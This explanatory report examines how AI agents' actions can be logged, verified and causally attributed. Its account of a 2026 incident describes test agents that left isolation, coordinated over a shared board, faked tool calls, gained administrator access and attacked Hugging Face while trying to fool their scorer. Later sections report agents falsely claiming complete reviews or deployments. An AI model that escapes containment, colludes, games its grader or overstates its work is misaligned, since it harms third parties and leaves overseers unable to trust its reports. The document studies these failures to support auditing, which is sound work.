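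A scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report recommends that developers of agents build audit interfaces where end users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. The logs behind the interface should cover inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also cover the agent's reasoning, including how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping the records coherent.

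A developer who already keeps transcripts can easily record most of this, including rejected plans if the model wrote them down. The exception is the influence of retrieved information, because software can log what the model received but not how much it affected what the model did.

### Reconstructing the conduct of 1,200 agents

A more serious incident, in July 2026, shows how much investigators can learn from records. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them used a shared internal server as a message board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each reconstructed what had happened, working from different records.

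Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on an outside machine the attackers had used. The quoted passage refers to "the agent" in the singular, although hundreds of agents took part.

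OpenAI could examine the incident from inside. Its technical report traces the agents' use of the server back to May, and the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. OpenAI also found that its own systems had raised alarms before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

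A second alert followed on 5 July, and OpenAI took the compromised server software offline. The leaders of incident detection and response still did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Tests resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI did not detect the activity behind the attack until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had much of the evidence by the end of June, but the people who could have connected it had not received it.

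METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account of the agents' conduct. METR evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

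At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set can't show what share of the agents joined the attack, because it may leave out agents that used the message board but attacked nobody. After METR raised the problem of completeness, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for mentions of the board and found 1,196, some of which were also in the first set.

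To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Most of the transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they held a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The second figure is rough, because a share near 90% in a sample of 100 has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, but they could not have measured completeness from the transcripts alone.

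The records provided a fairly detailed history. One agent set up the main board on 8 July to ask for help with a task that was impossible to solve as intended. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Another agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. By 11 July, most of the agents on the board were working on the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

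Other parts of the history are less certain. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. At least 96 transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had faked, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. The faked calls METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

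OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR left most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 of free API credits. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one did not make clear that a deceptive act was deceptive. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis,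 but was not confident that it would have noticed.

### The reason for an action

The investigators gave different explanations for the attack. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. OpenAI similarly said they had inferred that Hugging Face might host material and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

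METR's explanation seems the best supported. The agents had spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer before turning to Hugging Face, and many were already confident that their own tasks were impossible. But this explanation relies heavily on what the agents wrote to each other and in their chains of thought, and a model can write one reason and act on another. The investigators could have agreed on every action in the log and still disagreed about the motive.

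The woman would have the same difficulty even with a perfect log of Tuesday's task. The model might have written, "Insurance is billed monthly, so it counts as a subscription," just before it cancelled her policy, but she still wouldn't know whether it would have kept the policy if the insurer's email had been worded differently.

A robot's logged reason, such as "obstacle detected", can be as exact as SHRDLU's answers if the rule that turns the robot also writes the reason, but the agent has no such rule. To find out whether the email mattered, someone would have to rerun the task with the email changed, which requires the log to have kept the full text that the model received.

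## Proving that a record is complete and unaltered

The woman would get her log from the company that runs the agent, and the log may be evidence against that company. Suppose a pipe burst in her uninsured home on Wednesday. By Friday the company would have a motive to delete entry 7 or change its approval field to "approved by user". In an ordinary database it could do either without leaving a trace. Even an honest company couldn't prove that it hadn't altered the log.

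*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company also found none.

Reading a record carefully doesn't reliably reveal alterations either. The same researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and showed the copies to people and to AI models. The human panel flagged 37% of the altered copies as altered, along with 10% of the originals. One model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals.

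### Integrity, completeness and consistency

A record has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the software wrote them. It is complete if it contains every event that should be in it. Its copies are consistent if everyone who asks for the record gets the same one, or a later version that only adds entries at the end.

A record can have any two of these properties without the third. If the software never wrote entry 7, the record is incomplete, even if the other entries are untouched and every copy is identical. If the company edits the approval field on Thursday and sends everyone the edited version, the record has lost its integrity, even though it still covers every event and the copies match. If the company kept two logs from the start, one for the woman and one for her mortgage lender, with different approval fields, the logs are inconsistent, even if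 both list every event and neither has changed since Tuesday.

A record with all three properties can still contain a false entry, if the software wrote it falsely in the first place.

### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. So someone who kept only the hash of a log could detect any later change to it.

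A log grows, so designers often link its entries in a hash chain. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed authorisations, uses the standard formula, which in simplified form is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. If somebody alters entry 4, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

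The formula contains no secret, however, so the company could alter entry 4 and recompute the rest of the chain in well under a second. A digital signature wouldn't prevent this, because the company could sign the new version with its own key. The chain protects the woman only if somebody outside the company already holds one of the later hashes. Chains are also slow to check, because someone who holds the last hash of a 10,000-entry chain needs every entry after the seventh to confirm that the seventh belongs to the chain.

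### A Merkle tree with eight entries

A Merkle tree makes that check much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. Adding the agent's closing message to the woman brings Tuesday's log from seven entries to eight. The software hashes each entry, then joins each pair of neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, and repeats this until one hash is left, the root.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
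| Pairs | h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4), h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6), h78 = H(h7 ‖ h8) |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78) |
| Root | H(h1234 ‖ h5678) |

Suppose an outsider has held the root since Tuesday night. To prove that entry 7 is in the log, the company sends the woman the entry and three hashes: h8, h56 and h1234. Her software then does the following:

1. It hashes the entry to get h7.
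2. It joins h7 with h8 to get h78.
3. It joins h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. It joins h1234 with h5678 to get the root.

If the result matches the outsider's root, entry 7 was in the log on Tuesday exactly as she sees it now. This is an inclusion proof, and she can check it without seeing the other seven entries.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. A log of 10,000 entries needs fourteen levels, because thirteen hold only 2¹³ = 8,192 entries and fourteen hold 16,384. A proof therefore contains up to 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes.

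A consistency proof shows that a later log only adds to an earlier one. For example, the outsider may have saved the root h1234 when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, the company sends h5678, and the outsider hashes it together with h1234. The result will equal the new root only if the first four entries are unchanged.

### Zhang's Right to History

Certificate Transparency already uses Merkle trees of this kind for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. *Right to History* (Zhang, February 2026) applies them to agents that run on people's own computers. Zhang claims that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable and tamper-evident record of every action an AI agent takes on their own hardware. Starting from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's work on rights over information, Zhang argues that a person who is allowed to see the data held about them should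 also be able to see what an agent did for them. Zhang objects that current rules assume a provider with a central log, which someone running an agent at home may not have.

The system is called PunkGo, and only its core program, the kernel, can write to the log. The kernel treats the language model as untrusted. Each agent has a budget of "energy", a unit tied to the computer's capacity. The budget stops one agent from flooding the system. When an agent submits an action, the kernel checks the agent's permissions, works out how much energy the action requires and reserves that amount from the budget. It then checks the format, deducts the energy, adds the action to the Merkle tree and returns a receipt.

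The owner can also require approval for certain actions. The kernel then logs the request and waits. If the owner refuses, the agent still pays 20% of the cost, which discourages it from probing for limits. With such a rule for cancellations, Tuesday's agent would have had to wait for the woman's approval before cancelling the insurance.

Zhang states five invariants, properties that must hold at all times:

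- **Append-only:** the log grows only at its end, and committed entries never change.
- **Completeness:** every action that is within the agent's permissions and budget leaves an entry.
- **Integrity:** the root always matches the current contents of the log.
- **Boundary enforcement:** the kernel never commits an action outside the agent's permissions.
- **Energy conservation:** no agent's balance falls below zero.

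The tests were small but sensible. Zhang edited an entry directly in the database, bypassing the kernel, and its proof then failed against the original root. In another test, separate verification software accepted all ten inclusion proofs. On a desktop computer, the median time to process an action was about 0.7 milliseconds for reading and just under 1.3 milliseconds for the other types. The kernel handled about 400 actions a second, far more than a personal agent needs. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof took up 448 bytes. Producing it took 19 milliseconds because the prototype first loads every stored hash, which also forced Zhang to abandon a test with 100,000 entries.

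The completeness invariant covers much less than the entitlement does. The agent carries out actions itself and then reports them to the kernel, which, as Zhang acknowledges, records what the agent claims. If an agent cancelled a policy and didn't report it, the log would not show the cancellation. Refused actions also leave no entry, so in a test of 20 actions the five forbidden ones were missing from the record. Zhang defends this as a trade-off and suggests logging refusals as an option. Logging them seems the better default, since an owner would surely want to know that an agent had tried to get into forbidden files.

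An owner with full control of the machine can also stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the whole tree. That does no harm when the owner only wants to check on the agent, but an owner whose record is requested by a mortgage lender may have something to hide. Zhang proposes protected hardware and publishing the roots as remedies, but the prototype has neither. Zhang is an independent researcher working alone, and the proofs are sketches that no software has checked. The entitlement also covers only a person's own hardware, so it wouldn't cover the woman's agent if that runs on the company's servers.

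### Events that nobody entered

A missing event is harder to detect than an altered one. Software can hash only the data it receives, so an event that never reached the log has no hash and produces no mismatch.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that a log alone cannot show whether an agent left something out of it. In one possible history, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In another, it sends the same two and a third without permission, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures. Any rule based only on the log must therefore give the same verdict on both histories, and if that verdict is definite, it will be wrong for one of them. An auditor who has only the log must answer "undecidable".

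Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by a program that runs a coding agent, then made the program falsify the record as it wrote it. In 14 runs the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. Gaps can also arise unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used program of the same kind, rejects some replies from the model, such as those with several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program.

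*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log, lists completeness as something it does not attempt. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can be true only of entries the operator has already logged.

The most direct remedy is to route every action through a gateway that records it. *HANSARD* (2026) places recorders at five points an agent must pass to act: calling a model, using a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory and delegating work. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entries 41 and 43 exist, an auditor knows that 42 is missing. The numbering can't reveal an action that bypassed the recorders, so the operator has to block every route around them. In their later tests, Dai and colleagues confined 84 runs to a network whose only exit led through their logging program, and no other outside connection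 succeeded.

An auditor can then compare the agent's log with the independent one. An entry that appears only in the independent log was omitted from the agent's, and an entry that appears only in the agent's log was probably invented. This method caught all 28 falsified runs. In a further test with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The earlier check of METR's transcripts against 100 messages from the agents' board applied the same idea on a small scale.

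An AI attacker that knew the method's rules got 35 fabrications past the check by reusing genuine sentences from the record, until the researchers tightened a rule. The method also assumes that whoever keeps the independent log is honest. Dai and colleagues tested that assumption by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their log byte for byte.

The insurer's record could serve this purpose for the woman, but a second record may not show who acted. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a firm's mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows three. A person may have used the same account, so nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth. The insurer's log could leave the same doubt about who made the cancellation.

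Publishing the root, for instance through a timestamping service or on a blockchain, protects against later changes. If the company had published the root on Tuesday night, it couldn't have removed entry 7 on Friday without being caught, and the woman and her lender could have compared their copies against it. An event that never entered the log would still be missing, but the company would have had to decide on Tuesday to leave it out, before the pipe burst and before it knew anyone would ask. I expect that would remove much of the temptation to omit events.

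### Evidence of which model ran

Entry 3 of the log names the model version of 2 November, but the only evidence for this is the provider's claim, which hardware attestation can support. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware hashes the software that loads there and signs the hash with a key rooted in the chip. A verifier compares the signed hash with the hash of the expected software. That software must also check the hash of the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

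Attestation adds little overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that throughput fell by 4–8% when models ran in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips, and by less with larger workloads. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that attestation itself added no overhead beyond that of the protected mode on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after tuning, protected Blackwell chips run almost as fast as unprotected ones.

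*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that the verifier still has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. A cryptographic proof of computation removes the need for that trust. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights. For each reply, the provider writes the model's arithmetic as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The verifier tests the proof with random challenges, which a false proof would almost certainly fail. The verifier needs neither the weights nor the provider's hardware to do this.

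Until recently, this took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, based on the zkLLM system taking 803 seconds to produce a separate proof for each token. Newer systems can prove a whole sequence at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares one such system, from MoonMath.ai, with zkLLM and with Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens | Proving time on one GPU | Proof size |
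|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | Under 200 kB |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which 16.2 billion used per token | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the GPUs and the statements proved differ. FlashProve's default proof covers a single new token, while Sable's covers every token of the reply. Sable's proof takes about 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. One processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

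Sable's proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights. Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and Sable's version picks the same next token as the ordinary model at only 86.3% of positions. The proofs are meaningful only if the provider serves customers the whole-number version.

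Song proposes checking the ordinary calculation instead, by testing random samples of it. At the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a much faster check, but it relies on weaker assumptions about how models behave. It commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove it.

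For the woman, a proof could show that the version of 2 November wrote the to-do list from exactly the text in entry 3, but not that the insurer's email in that text was genuine or that the log contains every call to the model. If Tuesday's task took a dozen calls of 4,096 tokens each, proving them all with Sable would cost about 77 cents. The whole-number calculation gives the same result every time, so a company that kept the inputs could presumably wait and prove only the calls a customer disputes.

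## Finding which step caused an outcome

A causal account of an agent's run is a claim about what would have happened if one step had gone differently. For example, a log may show that the agent read the insurer's email and then cancelled the insurance. To show that the email caused the cancellation, we would need to support a further claim, such as that the agent would probably have kept the insurance if the email had not said "monthly plan". Even a complete and unaltered log can't establish this, because it only records what happened.

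*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that researchers commonly collect finished transcripts and ask a person or a language model to name what went wrong. Someone who only reads a transcript can't tell a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. Good scores on tests of this skill may also mean little, because *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step as the cause is correct 67–96% of the time on existing test sets.

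### Replay with one change

The direct way to test a causal claim is to run the episode again with one change:

1. Restore the agent and its surroundings to their state just before the step in question.
2. Change one thing.
3. Let the agent continue, and record the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times, because a language model picks its words partly at random.
5. Do the same without the change, for comparison.

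*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five changes an engineer can make: letting the model take the step again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the text the model has read, and switching to another model.

In the insurance case, the engineer would restore the state just before entry 3, where the model wrote the to-do list, and replace "monthly plan" in the email with "home insurance policy". If the insurance ended up on the list in 80 of 100 runs with the original wording and in 10 of 100 with the new one, the original wording would account for most of the risk of it being listed. Researchers would have to experiment inside the network to learn how the model got from those words to the list.

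An agent may do better on a second try by luck, so testing a repair requires comparison runs. Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed. They asked 13 models to repair each run by replacing one action. For each repair, they restored the earlier state, checked that every recorded observation came back byte for byte, and let the same agent finish the task five times. They then subtracted the success rate of placebo runs, which replayed the agent's original action at the same point. The best model's repairs raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Forcing a strong model to make its repair at the last step lowered its result by 17.1 points, so the strategy of always naming the last step no longer worked.

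A successful repair doesn't have to correct the original mistake, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. If the agent had asked the woman before entry 7, she would have kept her policy even though the agent had misread the email. *CausalFlow* (2026) has the same limit, since it also looks for small changes that turn a failure into a success.

### Fresh randomness or the original randomness

After changing one step, the engineer has to decide whether to give the later steps fresh random numbers or to reuse those from the original run so that only the changed step differs.

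Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how much depends on this choice, using an artificial chain of four steps. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is a coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 1, a retrieval of information, is also a coin toss.
- Step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 3, the tool call that carries out the decision, copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time.

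The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the recorded run, the four results were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. A step's score is the average outcome when that step is drawn again, minus the recorded outcome.

| Step | Role | Score with fresh randomness | Score with original randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
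| 3 | Executing tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When later steps are rerun with fresh randomness, an irrelevant step gets the same score as the decisive one. If the engineer resamples step 0, the retrieval is resampled too. The retrieval comes out as 0 half the time, step 3 usually matches it, and the average outcome falls to 0.5. Starting the resampling at the retrieval has exactly the same effect. Mahale proves that this tie occurs on every run of the chain, so more reruns wouldn't break it.

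With the original randomness, the retrieval's coin lands as it did before, so redrawing step 0 changes nothing. Redrawing the retrieval can still change the outcome, because step 3 copies whatever the retrieval produces. The outcome is then 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is again 0.5.

This method fails on about one run in ten, when step 3 reverses the retrieval, producing 0 if the retrieval produces 1 and 1 if it produces 0. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval, which is the decisive step, scores exactly 0, just like the irrelevant steps. Using fresh randomness also gives the retrieval a score of 0 on these runs. But if the engineer freezes step 3 at its recorded result and redraws only the retrieval, the average outcome moves by 0.25, so the retrieval does have an effect.

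A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. Exact cancellation requires the two steps to have equal weight in the outcome, and it never occurred when Mahale tried other weights. Partial cancellation seems more likely in a real agent, and it could make an important step look minor.

A step can also score zero because it always comes out the same way. If step 3 always copied the retrieval, drawing it again would never change its result, even if the outcome depended heavily on it. A score of zero should therefore be reported with how often the step changed when it was drawn again.

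All these results come from algebra and simulation on a chain that Mahale constructed. Mahale also specified an experiment on a live system that makes regulated decisions, but had no access to one and did not run it. Nobody therefore knows how often a misleading zero would turn up in deployed systems.

### Why two answers can both be right

Shah had already noticed that fresh randomness makes irrelevant early steps look important. To correct for this, he uses a point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose score is distinguishable from zero. That step is the last point at which a different decision could have rescued the run.

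Mahale compared Shah's rule with one that selects the step with the largest score under the original randomness. Over 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule selected the executing tool call every time, while the other rule selected the retrieval in 52. In the remaining eight, step 3 had presumably reversed the retrieval and left it with a score of zero.

Shah's rule identifies the last point at which the outcome could have changed, while the other rule identifies the step whose own result made the difference. In the insurance case, the agent misread the email at entry 3 and sent the cancellation at entry 7. If the woman asks where the mistake was made, the answer is entry 3, and the remedy is to stop the agent from treating insurance as a subscription. If she asks when her policy could last have been saved, the answer may be entry 7, and the remedy is to require her approval for cancellations.

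Shah's own example is closer to the first question. A customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and issues it. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that issued the refund, because it followed mechanically from the decision. His rule rules out that step only if it really is mechanical. In Mahale's chain, step 3 still has a 10% chance of going the other way, so the rule selects it. If that chance were zero, the rule would select the retrieval.

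This also means the rule can point to different steps in the same log, depending on how many reruns the company pays for. Suppose the agent, with insurance already on its list, decides against cancelling in 5% of reruns of entry 7. An engineer who does ten reruns has a 60% chance of never seeing this and would then blame entry 3. After several hundred reruns, the engineer would almost certainly have seen it and would blame entry 7.

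*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) explicitly includes the question in its test, which looks for the earliest visible step that commits the agent to the aspect of an action that the question is about. A causal account should likewise state which question it answers, as Mahale recommends.

Sometimes an outcome depends on more than one step. Suppose the woman lost her policy because the agent both misread the email and decided not to check with her. Changing either step would have saved the policy, so testing them one at a time gives each the full blame. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each step adds to every combination of the other steps. In a synthetic test where two steps had to fail together, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and assigned almost nothing to a third step. The correct total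 was 0.91.

### What a log must hold for replay

Each part of a replay depends on something that the software must store during the original run. Mahale derives twelve requirements in this way, partly because the EU's right to an explanation already applies while its logging duty does not. The most important for a rerun are these:

| What the log must hold | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received at each step | The engineer must change one thing and keep the rest |
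| Model version, supporting software and type of chip | A different version or chip may give a different answer to the same text |
| The random draws, or a key that regenerates them | Without them, later steps draw fresh randomness |
| Every tool result, and when the agent received it | The inbox or the insurer's website may have changed since |

The nine-field log entry already includes the text, the model version and the tool results, but not the random draws or a description of the hardware and software.

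Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that replays can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they diverged from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every divergence. The final result was the same throughout, so a check of outcomes alone would have missed the problem. An engineer should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original run as well as with other replays.

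Mahale's solution is to calculate each random number only from the run's identifier, the step number and the number of the rerun, so that any later replay can regenerate it. This takes no extra work if the developer plans for it, but nobody can add it to a run that has already happened.

The same random number can still select a different word once the text has changed. Software commonly divides a line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each token and proportional to its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains the random number. If a token near the start of the line becomes slightly more likely, every later stretch moves. Mahale simulated two sets of probabilities that differed by 18%. The same random number picked the same token 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but only 0.4% of the time with 100,000. A better method picks the same token 82% of the time with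 either vocabulary, but it needs the original probabilities, which take a lot of space to store. Mahale has not tried either method on a language model.

Tools raise a more practical problem, because an engineer can't cancel the woman's insurance a hundred times. A replay has to use a simulated tool that returns the recorded reply. If the altered agent emails the insurer with a question instead, the log contains no reply to that email, so the engineer has to make one up. Shah used only simulated tools and left real ones out of scope.

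### Why identical requests can give different outputs

Storing all of this may not be enough, because a model on a shared server can give different answers to the same request even with random sampling turned off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

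Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change the calculation for the woman's agent. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab sent one open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at a setting where the software always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies were the same. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, fixing the random seed (the number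 that starts the random sequence) controls only the choice of tokens, not this numerical variation.

The correction slows the server down. In a separate test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, and *CoRun* (2026) found that such methods reduced the amount of work a server could do by up to 74%. LMSYS's version also lets users set a seed for each request, so that even randomly chosen text can be repeated.

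Newer work has made repeatable output much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the server's load changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. They noticed that many fast calculation routines already give the same result in any batch, and that results differ when the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Fixing the choice of routines in advance made the output repeatable at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes.

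*BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size of the batch instead. Another system, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes its overhead as roughly proportional to those requests' share of the traffic. That would suit agents well, because a company could limit that overhead to tasks that involve payments or cancellations.

These methods are for organisations that run a model on their own servers. Even there, the feature is still in beta and off by default in vLLM, a widely used open-source program, according to its *Batch Invariance*. Customers of closed models get weaker assurances. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a "best effort", and Microsoft warns that replies can vary even when the seed and the reported server configuration match. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer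 could not find the setting in OpenAI's newer interface.

A company that rents its model can still use replay to estimate probabilities. It should first rerun the task many times without changing anything, to measure how much the results vary. Mahale's rule is that nobody should report an effect smaller than that variation. The company also needs continued access to the model that ran on Tuesday. If the provider withdraws the version of 2 November, nobody can rerun entry 3, however good the log is.

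## What the system says about itself

The quickest way for the woman to learn what happened to her insurance is to ask the agent. A self-report is what a model writes, when somebody asks, about its own actions, reasons or condition. It arrives in seconds, uses plain language and costs almost nothing, so it does well on intelligibility and affordability. Trusting its accuracy depends on an argument that people seldom spell out:

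1. The model took part in the events.
2. It has access to information about them.
3. Its developers trained it to tell the truth.
4. Therefore its report is accurate.

The first premise can fail in ordinary circumstances. A language model doesn't retain what happened on Tuesday. On Friday the agent's software gives a model the stored text of the task, and the model writes an answer from that text. If the company replaced the model on Wednesday, the new model took no part in the cancellation, but it will probably still write "I cancelled".

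### Claims of finished work

The second premise usually holds for actions, because the agent's tool calls and their results are in the text the model reads. False reports about actions therefore mainly test the third premise.

An early case came in April 2025, when the research group Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an OpenAI reasoning model. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) cite it among investigations confirming that agents claim actions they never took, and measure how often newer models do something similar.

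The researchers gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The files were short enough for a model to take in all at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Another model then compared each report with the list of files read.

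| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | – |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models in the same family did no better. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that read something from every file.

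Some agents delegated parts of the job to subagents. This weakens the first premise again, because the main agent then reports on work it didn't do. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate. The agents covered more files, but when a review was still incomplete, they didn't disclose the gap in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers used only five jobs, and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary use. It compares a sample of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the agents' records, and finds at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

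The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. In another, it reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that was for the previous version. A user who saw the passing tests or the healthy service would have had good reason to believe the agent's report.

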